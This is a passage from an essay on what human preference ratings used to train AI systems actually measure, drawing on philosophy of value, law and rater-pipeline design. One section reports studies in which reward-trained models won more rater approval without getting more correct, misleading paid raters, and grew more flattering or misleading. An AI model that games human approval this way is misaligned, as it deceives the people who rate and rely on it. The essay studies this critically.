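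Raters with firm opinions may still be judging different things. One might take "helpful" to mean informative, another might take it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third might want something she can act on. Each may be consistent, so asking them the same question twice would not reveal that they interpret the word differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many ratings reflect stable preferences, particularly when one answer is clearly better, but they worry more about questions of value. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that the inconsistency is skewed in a particular direction. These results show that the verdict depended heavily on which raters were included, but not that the remaining raters were right, since a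 person can be consistently wrong.

Asking raters to confirm their choices may not help much. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts, and participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. In a separate experiment, Wu corrupted the labels used to train reward models. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the reward signal but barely changed the standard accuracy measure, so a developer who relied on that measure could miss a serious problem.

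### Raters who accepted wrong answers

To observe rater error directly, researchers need a way to measure quality without relying on the raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, chose two tasks that allow this. In one, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (units of text, usually a little shorter than a word) and argued for its answer. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had already decided which answers were correct. In the other, a model wrote a program, and an average of 34 tests checked whether it worked.

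The researchers trained small language models, with about seven billion parameters, on rewards designed to imitate human approval. They then asked people to judge 250 outputs per task from before training and 250 from after. For the reading task, they recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per answer. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

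One version of the reading task used a reward model trained on judgements of similar answers, and the other used one trained on general chatbot preferences. Approval rose in all three set-ups, but correctness barely improved. The last two columns below give the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

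| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters made more mistakes on the programs after the model was trained than before, even though they spent slightly longer on them, 558 seconds compared with 540. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on correctness itself, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

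Researchers now dispute how far this result, which seems to strongly support the evidence view, applies to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that in the reading task the reward model received none of the story. In 86–88% of cases, the language model received an extract too short for it to work out the answer. Training under those conditions could not teach the model to answer correctly, only to give more convincing answers.

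When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They repeated only the version with the general reward and did not repeat the human study. The programming task had milder problems of the same kind, which they did not try to correct.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original authors. They say that cutting texts short is common in practice, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because people with little time cannot check a long article either. They stand by their claim that the effect was unintended. Their critics accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

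The 2024 study still shows that approval can rise considerably without any gain in quality, and that people paid to be accurate may not notice. It is much weaker evidence about how often this happens when the models have the information they need. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in another setting. After a model was trained on feedback, more than 80% of its responses received the top rating, 48% more than before, and four kinds of misleading language became more common in a test about selling products.

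The reading task results are compatible with the view that approval defines quality. The correct answers also came from people, who had more time, and having plenty of time plausibly counts as a favourable condition. The study refutes only the crude claim that whatever a hurried rater accepts is right. The programming task is harder to reconcile with the view, because the tests can show that even a rater with plenty of time is wrong, as the ruler does with the square tile.

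### Whether ratings can separate values from errors

The main objection to the evidence view is that in the equation A = Q + ε, only the sum of quality and error is observed, so any level of quality fits the ratings if the error is chosen to match. In the example with 1,000 answers, the figure of 2.3 depended on the assumption that half the variance in ratings was error. The same ratings would have implied a quality of 4.6 for the winner if there had been no error, and an expected quality of 0 if they had been all error. Disagreement between raters can reveal random error, but not a bonus that all of them give.

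Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns that into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer who sees only the behaviour has to work out both. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

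A rater who always chooses the longer of two answers may like long answers and choose well. She may also hate them and always choose the one she likes less, or have no preference and click from habit. Most people would guess that she wants thorough answers and mistakes length for thoroughness. All four explanations predict the same clicks, so collecting more clicks won't help determine which is correct.

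Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with this sort of problem, makes things worse here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The first three explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour. The sensible one also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates, so it is probably longer, although they argue for this without proving it. They do prove that reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the length. A sensible account of what somebody wants is therefore about as simple as the claim that she wants the exact opposite and always fails to get it.

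One of the simplest explanations of a rater's choices is that she wants whatever she chooses and never makes a mistake. This explanation is very close to the crude view that approval defines quality, and no number of ratings could refute it.

Proponents reply that developers can use evidence other than ratings, such as running a program, looking up a fact or waiting to see how a piece of advice turns out. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an early experiment in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters approved because it looked like a grasp. A developer who knows where the hand was and what the raters believed can conclude that the raters value grasping, and reward grasping instead of approval.

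Lang and Forré turn this into a general method. They suppose that a person values certain features of what an AI does, and gives feedback according to how strongly she believes each feature is present. If developers know the features and her beliefs, they can infer her values from the feedback, though some ambiguity may remain. For example, if she believed that every successful grasp she saw was also quick, her feedback would not show whether she valued grasping or speed. The ambiguity disappears if her beliefs vary enough across the examples. However, developers need to know what she believed to use the method, and they cannot learn that from ratings alone.

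Armstrong and Mindermann could answer that outside checks rely on assumptions too. A failed test shows that a program doesn't work, but approving it was a mistake only if the rater wanted a program that works. Asking her what she wanted doesn't fully solve this, because people's judgements of their own values and rationality can change with details as trivial as the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless, though. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and these judgements often agree, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone.

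The reply succeeds for code, where the assumption it depends on is hardly controversial. It is less convincing for a poem, where it is unclear what the ratings are evidence of. The rule for allocating hospital beds falls in between, because records can correct a rater's estimate of how many lives are saved but not the weight she gives to the sickest patients.

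## The view that quality is what deserves approval

Perhaps a poem's ratings are evidence that it deserves to be liked. On the merit view, a good output is one that deserves approval, whether or not it gets any. Suppose a feeble joke amuses everyone at an office party because they are drunk. The joke didn't merit the amusement it caused, so on this view it isn't funny.

Philosophers call accounts of this kind fitting-attitude theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, an attitude is fitting when its object merits it. Someone is lovable, for instance, if it is fitting to love them, not merely if people do or could love them. These theories still tie value to human responses, since they explain what is lovable in terms of love and what is funny in terms of amusement. But they also allow a rater to be wrong, because she can laugh at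 something that doesn't merit amusement.

The view that approval defines quality also allows for error, but its defenders must first specify which conditions are favourable for judging. A fitting-attitude theorist doesn't need to do this, and can say that an answer didn't deserve approval even if rested, attentive and well-informed raters all approved of it.

The difference from the evidence view is harder to see, since on both views every rater could be mistaken. On the evidence view, an answer merits approval because it is good, while on the fitting-attitude view, it is good because it merits approval. Many people find the second explanation backwards. The main reply is that it gives a simpler theory. If value comes first, then being admirable, being lovable and being shameful each seem to be a separate basic fact. A fitting-attitude theory needs only one relation, fittingness, and the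 various human responses it applies to.

In T. M. Scanlon's version of the theory, which he calls "buck-passing", to call something valuable is to say that its other properties give us reasons to respond to it in certain ways. If an answer is accurate and clear, those are two reasons to approve of it, and its being good is not a third. Scanlon's account also gives a reason not to define quality by such features alone. The good features of a proof may differ from those of a letter of condolence, but on his account they are all reasons for approval.

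The merit view also withstands the substitution that Socrates used against Euthyphro. If "good" means "deserving of approval", then "raters approve of answers because they are good" becomes "raters approve of answers because the answers deserve it". This explanation is not circular, and it would be false of raters who approved because they were bribed.

Whether an output deserves approval may depend on which facts count. In Christiano's example of the two boxes, opening the first box deserved approval given what the AI knew, but not given all the facts, because the diamond was in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the relevant facts vary with the property being judged. Someone can be blameworthy without anybody knowing it, but a claim's credibility seems to depend on the evidence a person has. A developer who adopts the merit view would have to decide which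 facts count for each task.

Most ratings are comparisons, and these raise a further difficulty because even a wholly fitting preference can reflect something other than quality. If you can save either a friend or a stranger from drowning, it seems fitting to prefer that your friend is saved, although neither outcome is better. Similarly, a rater might properly prefer a poem about her home town to an equally good poem about somebody else's. Such cases are a problem for the obvious account of comparisons, which is that one thing is better than another if it is fitting to prefer it. No solution has won wide acceptance.

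### Approval for the wrong kind of reason

If a demon will kill you unless you admire him, you have an excellent reason to admire him, but he isn't admirable. In Roger Crisp's similar case, the demon demands that you value a cup of mud. For Scanlon, a thing's being valuable means that there are reasons to value it, so the mud would be valuable, which is absurd. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason problem.

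Some of them think the threat is only a reason to want to admire the demon, or to try to get yourself to, and not a reason to admire him. One argument for this is that a reason for an attitude must be one you could adopt the attitude for, and people can't admire someone just because it would be useful. Mark Schroeder's example of Nate challenges this argument. Nate loves surprise parties but hates them if he knows about them in advance. If one is waiting for him next door, there is a reason for him to want to go, but he can't want to go for that reason because it disappears once he learns of it.

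Others accept that the threat is a reason to admire the demon and look for a way to exclude such reasons. An early proposal was that the right reasons concern the object of the attitude, while the wrong ones concern the benefits of having it. But the demon's threat to kill you unless you admire him is also a fact about the demon. A more popular proposal returns to fittingness. On this view, the threat may even mean you ought to admire the demon, but it doesn't make him worthy of admiration. Critics reply that they have no independent grasp of what "fitting" means, so the proposal tells them little.

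The kidnapped raters from the first section are in roughly the same position as the people the demon threatens. They have good reason to approve of the answers, but their danger doesn't make the answers deserve approval. The defining view excluded their ratings because the raters were terrified, whereas the merit view excludes them because the raters gave them to protect themselves. The merit view would therefore also exclude the ratings of a kidnapped rater who stayed calm.

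Flattery is a less extreme case. A woman asks a chatbot to assess her business plan, and the reply begins by calling her unusually perceptive. She enjoys this and approves. Her pleasure may be a good reason to keep using the chatbot, but it has no bearing on whether the assessment deserves approval. If she had asked for encouragement before a difficult meeting, the same warm words could have deserved approval. Whether a reason is of the right kind therefore depends on the task, so a developer can't write one list of illegitimate influences for every prompt.

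A rater who approves of an answer for its length usually does so because she takes length as a sign of thoroughness, not because she wants some benefit from approving. If the answer were thorough, that would be the right kind of reason to approve of it. Her mistake is about the answer, so a close reading could correct it, whereas a flattered user who reads closely might enjoy the compliment even more.

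This is harder to apply to ratings than to admiration, because giving a thumbs-up is an action. People can't admire a demon at will, but they can click a button for money, out of politeness or to finish sooner. These are ordinary reasons for clicking, but they have no bearing on whether an output is good. A developer who adopts the merit view therefore has to treat the click as a report of an attitude, because only the attitude can be fitting.

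### Why check the watch's battery?

Many developers would rather avoid the word "deserves". They can say instead that a good output is one that raters would approve of if they were better placed to judge. This still defines quality by approval, but under demanding conditions. The reason for adding those conditions is to leave people something to learn. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a post on a philosophy blog, objects that if disapproving of something is enough to make it wrong for you, then you are already as morally discerning as you could possibly be, and there is no point in reflecting.

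Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks what justifies this idealization. Checking that a watch's battery is charged makes sense, for example, because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch with a weak battery may show the wrong time. But if the watch's reading determined the time, then, as Enoch puts it, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading", and charging the battery couldn't make it more accurate.

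Developers train raters, give them time to judge and drop the careless ones. These measures make sense if raters are detecting a quality that outputs have whether or not anyone approves of them. But if the raters' approval is what makes outputs good, the measures would only change which outputs are good, and it is unclear why anyone should pay for that.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, sets out the other justifications that Enoch considers. One is that appealing to better conditions gives more plausible verdicts. Enoch replies that any number of theories could be adjusted to give the right verdicts, so this one needs something more in its favour. Another, from Lewis, is that when people are unsure whether something would be good for them, they already try to imagine it more fully and trust the desires that result. Enoch thinks they do this because they believe, perhaps without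 noticing, that there is an independent fact to discover.

Someone who thinks that our responses create value has a natural reason to count the responses we actually have, but counting those leads to terrible verdicts. Idealised responses lead to better verdicts, but the best reason to prefer them is that they track something independent of our responses. Enoch concedes that his objection doesn't defeat a theorist who admits to revising our idea of value instead of describing it. A developer who stipulates that "quality" will mean approval after twenty minutes' reading is in much the same position, and she can't assume that the outputs her raters approve of are good in anyone else's sense.

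Sobel gives an answer for theories of well-being on which what is good for you depends on what you want. His example is a test of which ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would have her clean her palate between flavours, vary the order and make sure no toothpaste lingers from the morning. These precautions give her an accurate impression of each flavour, and they don't assume that there is a correct favourite apart from her liking. Without an accurate impression, Sobel says, her desire is not really for the option but "for the option as it is falsely imagined to be".

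His reply applies well to some ratings. A rater who approves of a broken program because she thinks it works is approving of an imagined program. Letting her run the program ensures that she judges the real one. But the reply justifies only giving raters better knowledge of the output, including what it is like to read or use it. It gives no reason to replace a rater who fully understands an answer and likes it because it is cruel.

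Even complete information may be impossible to have. Sobel pointed out that nobody could know from experience what all her possible first kisses would be like, because after a few she could no longer experience another as a first. A rater choosing between two versions of the same joke has a milder form of this problem, since whichever she reads first spoils the other.

A referee put a more serious objection to Sobel. The taster had always wanted a flavour she would enjoy, and the test only told her which one that was. The information helped her find the means to a fixed end, but it didn't show that better-informed wants have special authority. Sobel replies that Enoch can't use this objection, because Enoch thinks that anyone who counts only a person's basic desires must also explain why those should count and the others shouldn't.

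Enoch also argues that actual desires are the natural starting point, because the attraction of these theories is that they connect a person's good to the person as she is. Sobel finds this unconvincing, since visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good without objecting that better-informed desires would be alien to them.

Enoch maintains the challenge in a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He observes that these philosophers rarely let all our actual responses determine what is valuable, and instead privilege some of them. Sobel does have a principled reason for privileging informed responses, so the charge that the choice is arbitrary looks too strong in the ice cream example. The charge still has force wherever the proposed improvement to our responses goes beyond information.

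Jurjako (2024), in *Normative reasons from a naturalistic point of view*, defends a broader class of theories about what people have reason to do. He begins with Bernard Williams's case of Jones, who orders a gin and tonic and is handed a glass of petrol by the waiter. Jones wrongly thinks he has a reason to drink it. Any account of reasons has to allow for mistakes like this, and Jurjako argues that allowing for them is enough to justify idealising. Idealising doesn't rig the verdicts, because it doesn't settle in advance which judgements are mistaken.

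He adds that response-dependent properties are dispositions, and dispositions always involve normal conditions. A glass that survives a blow because something protected it can still be brittle. Colour shows how this answers Enoch. A woman who sees a car under orange street lights may be inclined to call it blue, but withhold judgement when she realises the light is abnormal. She has a good reason to look again in daylight, even if the car's colour is just how it looks to people like her in daylight.

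This seems right, and it shows that the watch argument fails to separate bringing a particular rater closer to the standard from saying what the standard is. If a good poem is one that rested readers would enjoy, it makes sense to let a tired reader sleep before she judges it, because her response while tired is unreliable evidence of her response when rested. But we can still ask Enoch's question about why rested readers set the standard. Jurjako suggests that evolution may explain why daylight sets the standard for colour, since colour helps animals recognise mates and food most reliably in daylight. It is much less clear what would explain the standard for a poem or for advice.

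In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2026) uses what would move a rational person as the standard for reasons. He keeps this notion of rationality thin and deliberately open-ended, so that people can refine and negotiate it. That makes it less likely that he has built in the verdicts he wants, but it also makes the standard less definite. He is answering critics including Reitsma (2026), who objects to the idealised agent in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life* and argues that a simpler subjectivism would be enough. Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, thinks that both critics and defenders of idealisation have overlooked how different its roles can be.

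A developer who picks careful raters only to avoid random clicks commits herself to very little. Even someone who holds the crudest version of the defining view has reason to discard accidental clicks, since they don't express approval. If she also requires raters to read every answer to the end and run the code, Sobel's rationale is enough to justify that, and she needn't believe in any quality beyond their approval.

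Her choice between two equally attentive and well-informed raters is more revealing. If she keeps the one whose verdicts better match the answers she knows to be good, she is treating quality as something raters can get right or wrong, as Enoch says. She can then hold the evidence view or the merit view, but she can't also say that her raters' approval makes the answers good, unless she thinks her own approval is the kind that makes them good.

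### A third answer to Socrates

Walden (2015), in *The Euthyphro Dilemma*, thinks neither of Socrates' options is adequate for matters such as justice and value. We want morality to be "humane", which for Walden means grounded in human nature and within our reach, but also "aspirational", able to guide us in becoming better than we are. It is hard to see what we could aspire to if our attitudes make things good, or why goodness should matter to us if it has nothing to do with our attitudes.

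His alternative is a form of constructivism, the view that a property such as justice is the outcome of a procedure suited to the problem the property is supposed to solve. For John Rawls, the problem was how to organise a society whose members reasonably disagree. The usual complaint is that any such procedure still ties justice to a particular group's attitudes. Even if the group is enlarged from one person to a community or the whole world, it still makes sense to ask whether the group was right.

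Walden first considers repeating the procedure forever, so that no verdict is ever final. He rejects this because we can still think of an infinite series as complete, and then the whole series would be what makes societies just. He needs a procedure that nobody can think of as complete.

Walden argues that there is no complete collection of perspectives, and he models the argument on set theory. Given any collection of sets, you can form a further set from them, which is one reason to think there is no set of all sets. Similarly, however many perspectives you gather, someone can step back and take a further perspective on them. Macaulay, for example, studied how James II saw the revolution of 1688, and a later historian can study how Macaulay's own outlook shaped his account.

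If the procedure has to take in an unlimited range of perspectives, no person's or group's approval can make something just. But there is also no independent fact for the procedure to detect. Walden therefore answers "no" to both of Socrates' questions. In his account, reason's constant demand for scrutiny leads us beyond our current opinions.

Although the procedure never ends, Walden argues that a claim about what is just can still be true if the case for it would survive any amount of further scrutiny and information, an idea he takes from Wright. We can also have evidence that it would. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have confirmed it for numbers up to about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, which supports it without proving it. In the same way, a verdict that has survived many perspectives is more likely to survive the next. We can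 also expect some perspectives to make no difference. If we have heard from people who clip their fingernails, hearing from people who file them probably won't change our view of justice.

On Walden's account, no set of ratings makes an answer good, because another panel can always review the ratings and may find that the earlier panel was too easily impressed. At most, ratings predict what continued scrutiny would support. Anyone training a model has to stop collecting ratings at some point, and would then treat them much as the evidence view recommends.

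It is less clear that Walden has found a third option. He admits that the charge of subjectivism "is not without merit", since on his view values don't simply exist independently of us. If the charge is right, he says, his proposal becomes advice to subjectivists to leave their procedures open. A harder question is why surviving more scrutiny should make a verdict better. If scrutiny corrects mistakes, we need to know what they are mistakes about, and if it only adds opinions, a long process has no more authority than a short one. Walden answers that reasoning at all means submitting one's attitudes to scrutiny, so anyone who asks what is just has already accepted the demand. That explains why we should continue the scrutiny, but not how much weight each perspective should get. He allows the procedure to discount some perspectives heavily, presumably including a flattered rater's, but it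 is hard to say why hers should be discounted without some idea of what she got wrong.

### Can merit be explained without quality?

The merit view may have a similar problem. If approving of an output means thinking that it is good, then a good output is one that merits being thought good, which is true but doesn't explain what goodness is. W. D. Ross raised this objection in 1939 against A. C. Ewing, who had explained value in terms of fitting positive emotions. Ross argued that such emotions always come with the thought that their object is good. Ewing replied that they need only involve thoughts about the features that make it good. For example, someone can delight in a landscape because of the light on the water without thinking that the landscape is good.

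Ewing's reply works only for some ratings. If a rater is asked which response is better, her answer is itself a judgement about quality, so defining quality in terms of that answer is circular. If she is asked which joke amused her more, there is no circularity, because we can explain what amusement is without mentioning the funny. Some philosophers therefore accept fitting-attitude theories of particular qualities, such as being delightful or trustworthy, but give up on explaining goodness in general. Others, such as David Wiggins, accept the circularity and say that learning how value and response are connected is still illuminating. But then it is no longer clear that merit explains quality.

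Developers could try to avoid circularity by defining approval of an output as simply choosing it over another, since choosing doesn't require any thought about goodness. But people can choose an output for almost any reason, including money and fear, so developers must then specify which reasons count. The obvious answer is reasons that bear on whether the output is good, but that makes the definition circular again. Defining approval as mere choice therefore makes the wrong kind of reason problem worse. A richer definition, such as judging that an output is good, avoids the problem only by assuming what the theory was meant to explain.

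The remaining option is to treat fittingness as basic and leave it undefined. Many defenders of the merit view do this, and every theory has to leave something undefined. This is reasonable for jokes, since most people can tell a joke that deserved its laugh from one that got it because the audience was drunk. It is much less useful for writing instructions for raters of general advice. Raters told to approve of the answers that deserve approval would have no guidance until they were also told what makes advice good.

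## The view that raters have authority to decide

A developer who can't tell raters what makes advice good could let them decide what the system should do, much as voters choose a government without first agreeing on what good government is. On this view, the raters have the right to decide, and their decision stands even if it is mistaken.

### Final but not infallible

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explains how a verdict can be both binding and mistaken. People can play cricket without an official scorer, with each player applying the scoring rule as well as he can, and they mostly agree. Appointing a scorer whose rulings are final ends disputes sooner, but a scorer who is drunk or makes an honest mistake may record a run when the batsman never moved. The run counts, but the scorer's rulings are, in Hart's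 words, "though final, not infallible". Recording it was still an error, because the scoring rule hasn't changed and the scorer's duty is to apply it.

Hart contrasts this with an imaginary game called "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses, so the scorer can't make a mistake. A cricketer who says "that wasn't a run" is unofficially applying the same rule as the scorer, but a player who said this in scorer's discretion could only be predicting what the scorer will say.

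On the crudest version of the defining view, raters have what is called scorer's discretion: the better of two proofs is whichever one they choose. Someone who complained that they had chosen the worse proof would only have predicted their choice wrongly. On the authority view, she can be right that they chose the worse proof, and their choice can still stand.

Raters' authority has limits. Hart thinks a game survives a few plainly wrong rulings, but if the scorer often ignores the rule and the players accept this, they are no longer playing cricket. Similarly, a developer may ask raters to choose the more truthful answer and train on their choices. If the raters regularly choose falsehoods, it becomes hard to say that she is training for truthfulness.

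How much raters can get wrong also depends on their instructions. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* (Shiner, 2011) discusses an example from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol can choose the wrong men, even if no officer will ever review his choice. If he is ordered to take any five, he can't. Asking raters which answer is more accurate is like the first order, and asking which they prefer is like the second.

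### Trials and bets

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, draws a related distinction between procedures. A criminal trial should convict people if and only if they are guilty. Whether the defendant did it doesn't depend on the trial, and even a properly conducted trial can convict an innocent person. Rawls calls this imperfect procedural justice. (It would be perfect if the procedure were sure to succeed, as when the person who cuts a cake gets the last slice and so cuts it evenly.)

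In gambling, by contrast, no independent standard determines who should win. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the final distribution of money is fair, whoever ends up with it. Rawls calls this pure procedural justice. *Procedural justice* (2014), an entry in a reference work on Rawls, explains in terms that recall the *Euthyphro* that we judge a trial procedure by whether its outcomes are just, whereas a fair lottery makes its outcome just.

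When raters judge whether a proof is valid, their vote is like a trial verdict, because there is a correct answer they can miss. Their choice of a chatbot's tone may be more like the result of a lottery or a bet, with no correct answer apart from the outcome itself. The authority view can cover both cases, since a court's verdict is binding even when it is wrong.

Rawls adds that a fair procedure makes its outcome fair only if people actually carry it out. Almost any distribution of money could have resulted from fair bets, so that possibility alone doesn't make a distribution fair. But a reward model mostly scores answers that no rater has seen, so its scores are predictions of votes that nobody cast. This isn't a problem on the defining view, where quality is whatever raters would approve of. But if raters' authority comes from actually voting, a prediction of their vote doesn't obviously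 have the same authority.

### Three jobs a rater might be doing

Coyne compares authority with two other roles that raters' judgements can play. On his *extension* model, raters stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every output. A rater should answer as the designers would, and they can overrule her whenever they disagree. On the *evidence* model, a rater may know something the designers don't, so they would be irrational to ignore her. Her evidence may concern a fact, such as whether a dosage is correct, or her community's opinions, such as whether people find a word offensive. On the *authority* model, her verdict gives the designers a reason to act without first giving them a reason to believe anything.

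Under the extension model, a rating stands for the designers' judgement. The model leaves open whether that judgement defines quality or is only evidence of it, so it isn't a further view of what quality is.

Coyne argues that developers need to know which role they have in mind before they can design the rating process. The table sets out his advice, with separate rows for evidence about facts and evidence about opinions.

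| Role of the rating | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check | How to combine votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which output best fits company policy? | Compare raters with the designers and with each other | A majority verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Is this true, given what you know? | Compare raters with each other | A majority verdict is usually enough |
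| Evidence about opinions | A representative group, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Don't rely on agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Don't rely on agreement | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

Agreement among raters is a bad test in the last two rows because a representative sample of a divided population will be divided too. Dropping raters who dissent makes the sample less representative.

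Real projects rarely fit one row. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how the researchers hired about 40 contractors to produce the data for InstructGPT. They favoured candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time, and they answered raters' questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room. They wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Coyne reads this as extension. The instructions support his reading, since the researchers, not the raters, decided to put helpfulness first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

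But the researchers also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they could recognise sensitive speech about. Coyne thinks this fits the evidence model better, because it treats raters as knowing things the designers may not. The instructions for the final evaluations also told raters to settle borderline cases by asking which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which means consulting their own preferences rather than the company's.

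For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic largely let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They chose raters for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model and didn't screen them for agreement with the researchers, which was only about 63%. Because they hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd", Coyne classes the project as treating approval as evidence of quality. He objects that they also discussed hard cases with raters on Slack, which mixed the researchers' judgement into the evidence.

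About 20 people produced some 80% of Anthropic's rating data. Each rater chose between replies in her own conversation, so her choice was usually the only vote on that pair. Although the researchers had told raters that lying isn't helpful, the raters often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. Those choices were errors if the ratings were evidence of helpfulness, but if the raters had authority over what the model should do, Anthropic would have had a reason to train on the choices anyway.

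Coyne thinks authority and extension can't be combined, because selecting raters for agreement with the designers destroys the independence that authority requires. Authority is easier to combine with evidence, and here he cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts bind us partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because their members are chosen at random.

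A company can also misdescribe its raters' role by saying that they speak for the public while keeping only those who agree with its staff. It then appears to share responsibility for harmful outputs but keeps control of the outputs. Coyne likens this to "agency laundering".

### One vote, counted three ways

Suppose 100 raters compare two outputs and 60 prefer A. Assume that one output really is better, that before the vote it was equally likely to be either, and that each rater independently picks the better one 60% of the time. Each vote for A then multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote for B divides them by 1.5. The 40 votes for B cancel 40 of the votes for A, which leaves 20:

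$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{60-40} = 1.5^{20} \approx 3{,}300$$

The odds that A is better are about 3,300 to 1, so the 40 dissenters are almost certainly wrong. These odds depend heavily on the assumptions. If each rater is right only 51% of the time, they fall to about 2.2 to 1. If the raters form five groups of 20 and everyone in a group votes alike, there are effectively only five votes, and a three-to-two split gives odds of 1.5 to 1.

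Now suppose that the raters are voting according to taste. Of these raters, 60% prefer A, 40% prefer B, and nobody has made a mistake. If they are a random sample, the share of the whole population that prefers A is probably between 50% and 70%. Asking more people would narrow that range, but it wouldn't push the share towards 100%. But in the first case, more votes with the same split would make it increasingly certain that A is better.

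If the raters have authority to decide, A wins, but its win implies nothing about its quality. A vote of 51 to 49 would have been just as binding. B's supporters can accept the result and still think B was better.

A developer who ignores these differences may give the reward model the wrong information. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about 0.4 points. Training on all 100 votes puts A ahead by that small margin, which is fair if the votes reflect divided tastes. But if the votes are evidence about a fact, A is almost certainly better, and odds of 3,300 to 1 correspond to a lead of about 8 points. If the developer uses only the majority verdict, the training data won't show that 40 people disagreed.

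### Disagreement as error or as information

Developers often treat disagreement between raters as noise. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) attributes this partly to the usual loss functions, which assume a single target, and to developers organising the rating work to produce agreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that differences between raters express the diversity of human values and are not errors. It cites research in which combining raters' labels gave a model the same reward for a decisive choice whether or not the raters had largely agreed.

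This is right about some disagreements, but 40 raters who vote for a program that crashes aren't expressing a value. Other raters may have no preference to express. Suppose 100 raters split 60 to 40 for A, but 40 of them have no preference and click at random, 20 each way. The other 60 split 40 to 20, so two-thirds of the people with a preference chose A. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether raters have stable preferences before deciding how to combine those preferences, or before building a separate reward model for each person.

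Indifference among raters is less of a problem if they have authority, since elections also count the votes of people who barely care. But a fair procedure would presumably let people abstain. Bai and colleagues did something similar when they left out choices that raters had marked with the weakest available preference.

A developer can't tell from the amount of disagreement what caused it. Bai and colleagues found that raters who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the replies in sophisticated conversations were harder to choose between. A developer who dropped the raters with the lowest scores could have lost some of the most careful ones. People may also disagree about a poem, or about who should get a hospital bed, when it isn't clear that anyone is mistaken.

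### Separate pipelines

Coyne recommends splitting the rating task into parts and building a pipeline for each, because different kinds of judgement need different raters and checks. He would treat ratings of factual accuracy as evidence about the facts, and ratings of offensiveness as evidence about what the community thinks. He would leave style mostly to the designers, who own the product. For political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer, he recommends giving raters the authority to decide. That authority could cover whether the chatbot answers, but not the fact of who won.

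There is some evidence that raters agree more when they judge qualities separately. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed 69% of the time about helpfulness and 66.5% about safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall judgement. Some of the overall disagreement was probably about how much each quality matters. But higher agreement is an improvement only if raters are extending the designers' judgement or reporting facts. If they are representing a divided public, it isn't clear that they should agree more.

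Somebody also has to recombine the parts. *Safe RLHF* lets developers adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness during training, so the designers in effect decide how much safety is worth. Coyne acknowledges the problem and says developers can also ask whether designers, experts or representatives should set the weights on the parts. Someone must then decide who answers that question. As Hart says of appeals against a scorer, the process has to end with some fallible person's decision.

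### Whom do paid annotators represent?

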